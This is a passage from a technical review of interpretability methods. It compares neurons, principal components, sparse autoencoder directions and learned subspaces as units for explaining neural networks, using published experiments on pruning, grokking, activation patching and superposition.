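$$\tilde h = (h-\mu)U, \qquad \tilde W = U^\top W, \qquad \tilde b = b + \mu W,$$

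where the columns of $U$ are the components they keep. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, one network shrank from 2.4 million parameters to about 102,000, and its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 77.3%. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, another shrank from 144 million to 27 million and lost 0.7 percentage points.

These results show that a network can finish learning inside a small subspace found early in training. They don't show that the original network, when fully trained, used only that subspace, because the smaller network could adjust to whatever it had lost. In a separate network for CIFAR-10, the number of high-variance components grew from about 50 to about 200 between the second and fifth epochs, while test accuracy rose only from 70% to 75%. Waleffe and Rekatsinas suspect that most of the extra components were noise, but they didn't test this by removing them.

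SliceGPT (Ashkboos, Croci and colleagues, 2024), a method for transformers, uses PCA to rotate each layer's output so that a few coordinates hold most of its magnitude, then deletes the rest. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (Ning and Rangaraju, 2025) applies the same idea to an image classifier and compares deleting principal components with deleting neurons.

Rotating the neurons of a ReLU network would have changed its output, so they used an activation function that splits the vector $x$ into two parts, $x_U$ and $x_V$, and multiplies each by a number that depends only on the lengths of the parts. Rotating either part then only rotates the result, and the next layer can undo that rotation. In the rotated network, deleting a coordinate deletes a principal component.

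The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%. The principal components and the first set of neurons come from the same trained network. The last column shows results for a separate ReLU network.

| Parameters removed | Retrained? | Principal components | Neurons, same network | Neurons, ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.5% |
| 50% | No | 89.0% | 58.4% | 50.5% |
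| 70% | No | 85.1% | 10.0% | 18.6% |
| 90% | No | 28.7% | 10.0% | 10.7% |
| 70% | Yes | 88.2% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| 90% | Yes | 79.6% | 71.1% | 89.5% |

Before retraining, a network with 70% of its parameters removed still works well if it keeps its main principal components, but does no better than guessing if it keeps its main neurons. This is good evidence that it relied on directions that mix many neurons. However, the design makes that result likely, because the activation function treats rotated axes alike and so puts little pressure on features to align with individual neurons. It's less clear what would happen to principal components in an ordinary ReLU network, which Ning and Rangaraju couldn't test in the same way.

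Retraining nearly removes the difference at 70%, and the ReLU network then performs best. Accuracy before retraining is therefore the better test of what the original network used, because accuracy after retraining mostly reflects what the smaller network can learn. Ning and Rangaraju also didn't subtract the mean before PCA, so their leading directions may partly capture the mean activation. This makes sense for compression, which has to preserve the mean, but these directions aren't quite the components used to compute the PC share.

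### Accuracy is a weaker test than output change

A classifier's accuracy depends only on which output is largest. Suppose the right answer scores 0.6 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.5. If deleting some directions reduces the right answer's lead by 0.2, the prediction changes. If further training raises the right answer's score to 1.0, the same deletion no longer changes the prediction, even though it changes the outputs just as much. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the network had stopped using those directions.

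Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found this happening in practice. Grokking is a delayed form of learning in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. They studied it with addition modulo 97, in a one-layer transformer and in an MLP with 128 hidden neurons. For each weight matrix, they kept the $k$ strongest singular directions, left the rest of the network unchanged, and found the smallest $k$ that passed each of two tests. One required the network to keep 99% of its test accuracy. The other limited the change in its outputs:

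$$\|f_{[k]} - f\|_F \le 0.1\,\|f\|_F,$$

where $f$ is the table of all outputs on the test inputs, $f_{[k]}$ is the same table after the deletion, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

The two tests gave different results in the MLP. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, just after the network had learned to generalise, the number of directions needed for accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 of 128. The number needed to keep the outputs within 10% stayed at about 122, and reached 127 by the end of training. Meanwhile, the typical gap between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one had grown more than fourfold, so the predictions could withstand larger changes in the outputs, even though the outputs still depended on nearly every direction.

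The training objective helps explain why, since this MLP learned to output exactly 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 96. That target contains every Fourier frequency in equal amounts, so leaving one out changes the outputs by $\sqrt{2/97}$, or about 14%, which is already over the limit. MLPs trained with cross-entropy, a loss that only rewards scoring the right answer well above the others, ended with 70–81 directions.

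The transformer's outputs narrowed during training. About 3,000 steps before it reached 95% test accuracy, they needed 27–53 directions, depending on the matrix, and by the end they needed 8–13. That final range makes sense because the transformer's embedding relied on about four frequencies, each of which takes two directions. Transformers that memorised without generalising stayed two to nine times wider, so long training alone doesn't explain the narrowing.

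These tests delete directions from weight matrices, whereas the PC share measures activations. A matrix can have a strong direction even if its inputs have no component along it. But a matrix with only eight output directions can produce only eight-dimensional output, so the transformer's result does imply low-dimensional activity in some places. Mehendale and Chopra also ran one test on activations, in which the transformer kept its test accuracy with only about 17 of the 512 directions in its MLP hidden activations. This is close to the test of subspace selection that is missing for Zhong and Andreas's models, but it used an ordinary trained transformer, and Mehendale and Chopra did not report how much removing directions from those activations changed the output.

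Restricting matrices to their strongest directions kept at least 99% of the original accuracy, while random subspaces of the same size left 22.7% accuracy in the MLP and at most 12.5% in the transformer. A network can keep its accuracy without a direction and still be sensitive to noise added there. Adding random noise to the directions the MLP didn't need for accuracy reduced accuracy to 71%, while the same noise in the directions it did need left it at 92%.

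For a language model, the increase in loss or the divergence between the old and new token probabilities can measure the change in output. Accuracy is also worth reporting, because a 10% change in outputs may or may not affect performance on the task.

### Forcing a network into few dimensions

Even if a trained network relies on a small subspace, that subspace may not have enabled it to learn. Mehendale and Chopra compared when the transformer learned with when the effective rank of its MLP's input weights fell. All 29 successful runs memorised their training data within 250 steps, but reached 95% test accuracy anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after a run reached 95% test accuracy, whether the run got there early or late.

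They also restricted the rank from the start. Writing a weight matrix as a product $AB$, where $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows, limits its rank to $r$. If having few dimensions made the transformer generalise, a limit that still left room for the final solution should have helped. With the MLP's input weights limited to 32 directions, the transformer took 14,350 steps on average to reach 95% test accuracy, compared with 14,100 for the same product form without a limit. With limits of 24 and 16, some runs failed and the successful ones took longer on average. Restricting the embedding was worse, with 15 of 20 runs failing to generalise.

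Each setting had only five runs, and their timing varied by thousands of steps, so a small speed-up could have gone unnoticed. But the frequent failures make it unlikely that the transformer's learning was delayed by the time it took to reach low rank. It may need extra directions during training to reach a solution that later fits into a few.

In the MLP, rewriting a matrix as a product made learning seven to eight times faster even without a rank limit, so the rank-limited version needed a control with the same product form. An MLP limited to 64 directions took 2,450 steps, compared with 1,667 for the unrestricted product and 12,483 for the ordinary MLP. Without the control, the rank limit would have seemed to speed up learning when it actually slowed it.

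Zhong and Andreas's circuit-imitation experiment likewise concerns what random transformers can learn, not which components a trained model relies on.

### Directions that matter only when someone changes them

Researchers also look for subspaces by activation patching. Patching along a direction $v$ from input $A$ into input $B$ gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

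If the network then produces the output it would give for $A$, researchers may conclude that $v$ carries the relevant information. Makelov and colleagues show that this conclusion can be wrong, using a network with three hidden neurons. The network turns an input $x$ into hidden activations $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Only the third neuron carries the signal, because the first varies but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

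Suppose we now patch along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which mixes the first two neurons. With $x = 5$ for $A$ and $x = 1$ for $B$, the activation $(1,0,1)$ becomes $(3,2,1)$ and the output changes from 1 to 5, exactly matching $A$, even though the patch leaves the third neuron unchanged. The difference in the first neuron determines the size of the patch, and the patch activates the second neuron, which is inactive on every real input.

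They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences that named two people and then described one giving something to the other, and it had to supply the recipient's name. They used an optimisation method, distributed alignment search, to look for a direction that encoded which of the two names came first. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

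| What the patch replaced | MLP hidden activations, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the disconnected part is whatever the output matrix maps to zero. Because that matrix takes 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect. In the residual stream, the researchers used the part that isn't read by three attention heads known to be important for the task. The residual-stream direction works in all three tests. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing the whole MLP activation has a slight opposite effect. They got similar results with 100-dimensional subspaces, so the problem isn't limited to single directions.

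Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the idea that these effects are illusions. They show that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction fail. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron carries the signal, but its direction has a component that the output ignores. Patching along only the connected part preserves 20% of the effect, so the output moves from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore, and that a direction can include some of this variation and still describe the computation.

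They also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. A drop in preference can look large when the model had almost no preference to begin with. They also object that in a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the directions probably wouldn't work for others. Makelov and colleagues had tested the name directions on new names and sentence templates. They argue that shifting the preference by almost half is substantial for a single MLP, because several parts of the model normally contribute.

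The two groups largely agree on what GPT-2 does. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, the best direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer in about 70% of cases, while the best direction in the MLP changed it in about 4%, and the information seemed to enter mainly through attention. Their objection weakens the test that removes the disconnected part, but it does less to explain why replacing one direction of the MLP activation succeeds when replacing the entire activation fails. That comparison is the better reason to doubt the MLP direction.

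The dispute also shows that the right output measure depends on the claim. Accuracy is too lenient for testing whether a small subspace is enough, because it misses changes that don't alter the answer. It is the stricter measure for testing whether a patch controls the answer, because a patch can shift the relative probabilities of the answers without changing which one the model gives.

Removing a direction can mislead in the same way as patching it. In the three-neuron network, removing the activation's component along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ turns $(x,0,x)$ into $(x/2,-x/2,x)$, which makes the output zero for every input. The direction seems essential, although the network does not normally use it.

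Principal components are less exposed to this problem. Write $c = v^\top(h-\mu)$ for the extent of an activation along $v$. The part of the activation that one can predict linearly from $c$ is

$$c\,\frac{Cv}{v^\top C v},$$

while removal subtracts $c\,v$. The two are equal only if $v$ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix $C$, which is to say a principal component. Removing a component therefore takes out variation that occurs together in the data, whereas removing an arbitrary direction can create a combination that never occurs. In the three-neuron network, PC1 is $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$ and holds all the variance. Keeping it preserves the output exactly, and removing it makes the output constant.

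Principal components can include variation that the network ignores. In the MLP hidden activations of GPT-2 Small, a component could account for a large share of the variance yet lie almost entirely in the 2,304 dimensions that the output matrix discards. Removing such components would barely change the MLP's output, and keeping only them would ruin it.

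## Neurons, principal components or other directions as units of explanation

To explain a network, a researcher divides its activity into units and labels them one at a time. A unit can be a neuron, as in "this neuron responds to plural subjects", or a principal component or some other direction. Whether a layer's variance is concentrated in a few neurons (sparsification) or a few principal components (subspace selection) doesn't settle which unit to use, because a unit can carry a lot of variance without having a clear meaning, and some behaviours depend on units that carry very little.

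### Neurons

The best recent evidence for neurons as units of explanation comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how few MLP neurons are needed to reproduce subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should score "are" above "is" after "The parents", and "is" above "are" after "The parent". The paper uses four sentence templates, some with a distracting noun between subject and verb ("The secretaries near the cars").

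For each template, they estimated every neuron's effect on the gap between the two verbs' scores, using 300 pairs of sentences. They then kept the $k$ neurons with the largest estimated effects, set all the others to their mean activations, and measured the gap on 40 new pairs. Their measure of success, faithfulness, is

$$\frac{m_{\text{kept}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}},$$

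where $m_{\text{full}}$ is the gap in the unaltered model, $m_{\text{kept}}$ is the gap when only the chosen neurons vary, and $m_{\text{none}}$ is the gap with every neuron at its mean. If the full gap were 4, the kept gap 3.7 and the gap with no neurons 1, faithfulness would be 0.9. They also ran the opposite test, setting only the chosen neurons to their means, which should bring the same fraction close to zero.

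About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, averaged over the four templates. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, so 200 is about 0.04% of them. A neuron used at two token positions is counted twice, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

The measured size of the circuit (the set of units that produces the behaviour) depends on how well the researcher ranks the neurons by their effects. Testing each neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so Arora and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, which show how fast the score gap changes with each activation. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two versions of a sentence. With this method, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE directions. The difference disappeared with RelP, which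 holds the normalisation factors, attention patterns and gates at their current values and takes a single gradient. A poor ranking can therefore make a circuit look larger than it is, and a set smaller than these 200 neurons may exist.

These results are consistent with the low neuron shares in Zhong and Andreas's random transformers. Zhong and Andreas measured the residual stream, while Arora and colleagues looked inside the MLP, where the axes are fixed. When Arora and colleagues built circuits from the coordinates of the MLP outputs instead, the circuits had to be about 100 times larger. Each hidden neuron can write to all 4,096 output coordinates, so a behaviour that depends on one neuron may affect thousands of them.

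A small circuit is not evidence of sparsification. The circuit serves a single behaviour, and a language model could have a small group of neurons for each of thousands of behaviours and still spread its variance evenly, like the earlier layer whose neurons fire one at a time. Arora and colleagues also ranked neurons by their effect on the output, not by their variance.

Two hundred neurons is still a lot for one bit of information, namely whether a noun is singular or plural, which is the only difference between the two sentences in a pair. A single well-chosen direction in each layer might carry that bit. Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits can be as small as SAE circuits, but they did not compare neurons with principal components or with directions fitted to the task, so some other set of directions might give a shorter description.

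They also tested whether individual neurons have meanings. They asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and an automatic search found 257 important neurons. From these they picked 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for naming a capital. Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name capitals of other states. Adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

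This is strong evidence that some neurons are meaningful units. But Arora and colleagues chose the 23 by hand and left the other 234 out of their explanation. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Image classifiers provided related evidence much earlier. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared the image regions where each neuron fired with regions people had labelled as objects, textures, colours and other concepts. They counted the concepts that had a matching neuron, then rotated the layer's axes at random and counted again. Fewer concepts matched the rotated axes, even though these carried the same information. So the neurons in that layer were more meaningful than arbitrary directions.

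### Principal components

Random directions are a weak alternative to neurons, though. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They report that a few high-variance components explained much of the variance in activations, and that the components were significantly easier to interpret than the neurons. They conclude that explanations of networks like AlexNet should use a basis such as principal components.

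To test whether the network relies on the components, researchers removed them one after another, in order of decreasing variance, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. They did the same with neurons. In most layers, removing the top components reduced accuracy more than removing neurons did.

This is partly expected, because the top components always hold at least as much variance as the same number of neurons. A stricter test would remove enough neurons to match the variance of the removed components. Unlike setting a neuron to zero, removing a component can also make some activations in a ReLU layer negative, which the next layer never normally receives.

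The finding about interpretability is harder to explain this way, because higher variance doesn't make a direction more meaningful. The finding doesn't contradict *Network Dissection*, which compared neurons with random directions. In an image classifier, neurons could be easier to interpret than random directions, and principal components easier still.

Principal components are particularly useful when the inputs are all of one kind. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied PCA to GPT-2's activations on prompts containing terms for times or places. Of 768 components, 14 explained 90% of the variance for the time prompts, and 33 did so for the place prompts. A researcher can examine 14 components one by one, but they describe only those prompts.

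One good reason to doubt that individual principal components match the quantities a network represents is that the components must be at right angles. Suppose two independent features (properties of the input that the network represents) each have variance 1, and their directions are 60 degrees apart. PC1 then lies halfway between the two directions and holds 75% of the variance, while PC2 holds the other 25%. PC1 measures the sum of the features and PC2 their difference, so neither component corresponds to a feature.

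In an experiment with known features, PCA missed one of them. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, built a layer of 28 artificial filters that respond to striped patterns and differ in the width of the stripes, their angle, and the order of dark and light. The researchers applied PCA to the activations, generated images for points along each component, and looked for a change in one of the three properties. They found width and order but not angle, whether they used three components or six. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent and doesn't require the directions to be at right angles to each other, found all three.

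In the first layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, PCA found five of the seven properties the researchers expected, and ICA found all seven. In the second layer, PCA found six and ICA again found all seven. The researchers suggest that PCA may have missed the angle of the stripes because it requires its directions to be at right angles to each other. The evidence is modest because they judged the images by eye and knew which properties to expect, and they themselves warn about confirmation bias.

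PCA also ranks directions by variance, so the top components can leave out a feature the network depends on, as Lampinen and colleagues showed with their hard feature.

### More features than dimensions

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which *Toy Models of Superposition* calls superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, and there are too few neurons or principal components for each feature to have its own.

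Take a layer with two neurons and three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart: A is $(1, 0)$, B is $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and C is $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Exactly one feature is active on each input, with value 1. If A is active on half of the inputs, and B and C on a quarter each, then PC1 is the horizontal axis, with 60% of the variance, and PC2 is the vertical axis, with 40%. Measured from the mean, the inputs lie at these points:

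| Active feature | Position along PC1 | Position along PC2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | −0.75 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.75 | −0.87 |

PC1 separates A from B and C. PC2 measures the difference between B and C, so it corresponds to no single feature. If all three features were equally common, the components would have equal variance, and PCA could return any two perpendicular axes. The neurons are no better as units of explanation, since they lie along the same axes as PC1 and PC2 and each responds to more than one feature. But if we use the three feature directions, we can describe every input exactly with one active direction.

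The arrangement works only because the features don't occur together. If B and C were both active, the activation would be $(-1, 0)$, and measuring it along either B or C would give 0.5 instead of 1.

*Toy Models of Superposition* found that superposition requires features to be sparse. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that what matters more is whether features exclude one another, as the possible values of "the previous word" do. They trained a small network to compress 40 features into 12 numbers and reconstruct them:

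$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The features came in two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. The trained network left only 5.9% of the variance unexplained. It represented each group in five dimensions, where the feature directions overlapped, but kept the two groups at right angles. At most ten principal components would have to represent all 40 features, although the features have a clear structure.

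### Sparse directions

An SAE can learn more directions than there are dimensions, so it could find A, B and C in the example. It could also find thousands of directions in the residual stream of a language model, where the neurons' axes are arbitrary.

Inside the MLP, SAEs may add little to the study of circuits. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about as small and as faithful as circuits made of SAE directions, although the comparison isn't exact because the SAEs represented the MLP's output and the neurons were its hidden activations. Neurons also need no extra training and reconstruct the activation exactly. An SAE always leaves some error, which a circuit may have to include as a unit with no meaning. Arora and colleagues therefore recommend that new SAE methods include MLP neurons as a baseline.

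It can also be hard to tell whether an SAE direction means what its label suggests. Researchers often ask a language model to describe the texts on which a direction is active, then score the description by how well it predicts activity on new texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* found similar scores for SAEs trained on random and trained transformers. A good score is therefore weak evidence that training created the direction, because the structure of the text can produce clear labels even without training. Zhong and Andreas's random transformers solve their tasks, but a good label for an SAE direction wouldn't show that the model uses that direction to solve them.

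Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested labels more directly. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 SAE directions whose activity differed most between texts with and without step-by-step reasoning. They then inserted a few words associated with each direction (such as "wait") into texts without reasoning. This activated 45–90% of the directions, depending on the combination. For each remaining direction, they used a language model to write texts without reasoning that activated it, and to paraphrase reasoning so that it became inactive. No direction met their criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

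They offer a partial explanation based on the penalty that SAEs put on large coefficients. Suppose an activation during reasoning contains a fixed cue of size 1 and a varied part whose average squared length is also 1. Suppose also that the penalty shrinks every coefficient by 0.2 and sets those smaller than 0.2 to zero. The cue keeps a coefficient of 0.8. If the varied part is spread evenly over four dimensions, its coefficients are typically around 0.5, and about half of its squared length survives. If it is spread over 100 dimensions, its coefficients are typically only 0.1, and about 1% survives. In that case, the SAE represents the cue well but loses almost all of the varied part.

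Ma and colleagues prove that the recovered part shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Their model assumes that the SAE already has ideal directions, so it doesn't describe how training finds them. The result suggests that an SAE may be a poor tool for a behaviour that a network spreads over many dimensions.

A direction can also have different meanings in different texts. Sun and colleagues, who studied SAE directions in Gemma 2 2B that are active on many tokens, describe a pair of opposite directions in layer 12. In one text, one direction was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.

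Sun and colleagues increased the activity along each direction while the model wrote a continuation, and asked a second language model which direction's examples the continuation resembled. The judgements were "unclear" in 4.3% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 71.1% when they came from other texts. They suggest that the model may use such directions to keep track of the current topic, whatever it is, although the directions could also have a general meaning that is hard to put into words. If the directions do track the current topic, a single fixed label would not describe that use.

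### Small subspaces

Some quantities need more than one dimension to represent. In the random transformer for modular addition, the vectors for the numbers form a circle in the plane of two principal components. A researcher could explain the plane and each number's position on the circle, but it would be a mistake to interpret the two components separately, since other perpendicular axes in that plane could describe the circle equally well.

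Ordinary SAEs can break such a circle into many pieces. Suppose an SAE may use only one direction at a time for points on a circle. To bring every point within 10% of the radius, it needs 16 directions. For 1% it needs 158. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this for a feature that varies in $d$ dimensions. If the SAE may use at most $k < d$ directions at once for it, and must reconstruct activations of length $t$ to within $\varepsilon$, the number of directions it needs is at least

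$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. Once the SAE may use $d$ directions at a time, $d$ are enough.

An SAE might still learn the extra directions, because they can reduce the usual penalty on the coefficients. With two perpendicular directions, a point of length 1 on the diagonal between them needs two coefficients of about 0.71, which add up to 1.41. With a direction along the diagonal, the same point needs a single coefficient of 1, so the penalty is smaller. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the average loss, provided that activations are uniform over a sphere and the penalty isn't too large. The proof doesn't cover SAEs that limit the number of active directions instead of penalising the size of the coefficients.

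Their alternative, the subspace-aware SAE, learns groups of directions and switches each group on or off as a whole. For GPT-2 they used 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token. For each measure, the table compares this SAE's result with the best result from three ordinary SAEs with the same total number of directions.

| Measure | Subspace-aware SAE | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
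| Language-model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in predicting the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automatic interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption happens when the main direction for a general property is inactive or weak on some inputs because other directions have taken over its role. For concept families such as weekdays, colours and countries, Dalili and Mahdavi scored a group of six directions as one unit but scored each direction of an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) separately, which favours their method. The test of family members is fairer because it allowed every SAE at most six directions to predict, for example, which weekday a text mentioned.

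Counting units can also exaggerate the advantage of a subspace-aware SAE. In Mistral-7B, 77 directions of an ordinary SAE responded to the names of months, compared with eight groups of the subspace-aware SAE. Each group contains eight directions, so the comparison should be between 77 directions and 64. One of those groups contained all the months, arranged in a ring in calendar order, which is better evidence of the advantage.

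Dalili and Mahdavi then tested whether Mistral-7B uses these subspaces. On prompts where the next word should be a month, the model gave month names a total probability of 86.1%. Removing the activation's component in the month subspace reduced this to 40.9%, while removing the component in the weekday subspace reduced it only to 84.7%. The remaining 40.9% shows that the month subspace does not contain all of the model's information about months.

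PCA can also describe small subspaces if it is applied separately to different kinds of activations. Dalili and Mahdavi sorted 120,000 activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 256 clusters of similar activations and computed 16 principal components for each cluster. They reconstructed each of 30,000 new activations using up to 16 of these local subspaces. These reconstructions explained 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for 256 principal components computed from all the activations at once.

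Both methods use at most 256 dimensions for any one activation, but the local version can choose them from 4,096 stored directions, so some improvement is expected. A useful comparison would be an SAE with the same number of stored directions and the same limit per activation. The lower figure also suggests that massive activations had little influence on this sample, since PC1 alone would otherwise explain more than that.

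Huang and Hahn's method divides the whole activation space into subspaces without labels. It rotates the axes and splits them into blocks, then adjusts the rotation so that each activation has a close neighbour within every block. The reasoning is that if a block contains one group of mutually exclusive features, its activations fall along a few lines and lie close together. Mixing features from two groups in a block produces combinations that spread out. The method merges blocks that still share a lot of information.

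They tested the result on GPT-2 Small, using five pieces of information whose location in the model was already known, such as the previous token or the position of a sentence's subject. For each one, they changed the input so that only this information differed, and patched one subspace at a time. If the division is good, nearly all of the effect should come from one subspace. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and approaches 1 when one subspace has the whole effect. The table shows the average over the five tests, with and without adjusting for the subspaces' size and variance.

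| How the space was divided | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Randomly rotated axes | 0.21 |
| Neuron axes | 0.21 |
| Principal components, smallest variances in the smallest block | 0.32 |
| Principal components, largest variances in the smallest block | 0.38 |
| Clusters of SAE directions | 0.56 |
| Huang and Hahn's method | 0.71 |

Huang and Hahn found that neuron axes did no better than random axes in the residual stream. This is expected if the residual coordinates are arbitrary, and it contrasts sharply with Arora and colleagues' result inside the MLP. Principal components did better than both but stayed well below 0.6, the level Huang and Hahn consider satisfactory.

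The margin over PCA may be somewhat too large, because Huang and Hahn chose their method's settings by its results on these same tests and gave every other method the block sizes that their own had found. Grouping the principal components differently might do better. Their blocks also started at 32 dimensions, so the test gives little evidence about how well individual components or very small subspaces would work.

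A second experiment didn't rely on known circuits. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and asked it to complete the same sentence. The model repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. They then patched in activations from a version of the prompt with a made-up name, which the model could have no stored knowledge about. Patching a single 256-dimensional subspace of the 1,536-dimensional activations made the model give the false answer every time.

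Huang and Hahn also patched the same subspace from a version of the prompt in which only the first mention of the name had changed, so the model could no longer match the question to the false statement. This barely changed how often the model gave the true answer, so the subspace seems to carry stored knowledge but not information from the prompt. A different subspace of 64 dimensions showed the opposite pattern. They advise caution in interpreting these results because nobody knows the full circuit for this task.

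After finding a subspace, a researcher still has to interpret it. Dalili and Mahdavi point out that a subspace doesn't automatically come with meaningful coordinates, and they often had to work out by hand what varied inside a group. When the months of the year form a ring, position around the ring is an obvious coordinate, but a researcher with a block of 256 dimensions may need to start again with PCA or an SAE inside the block.

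### Matching the unit to the question

| Question | Suitable unit | Required check |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the MLPs produce one behaviour? | MLP neurons, ranked by their effect on the output | Keep only those neurons, then remove only those neurons, on new inputs |
| How do activations vary over a given set of inputs? | Principal components | Look for a dominant PC1, and confirm the components on a second half of the data |
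| Does a random transformer solve its task in a few dimensions? | The subspace of the top principal components, taken as a whole | Keep only that subspace and measure the change in the outputs, including on hard inputs |
| What does the residual stream represent on a particular input? | SAE directions | Try to trigger the direction without the labelled property, and compare with an untrained network |
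| How does the network represent a concept with many values, such as the month? | A small subspace | Patch it, and compare with subspaces for other concepts |
| Where does the network keep one known variable? | A direction or subspace fitted to that variable | Test it on new examples, and compare with patching the whole activation |
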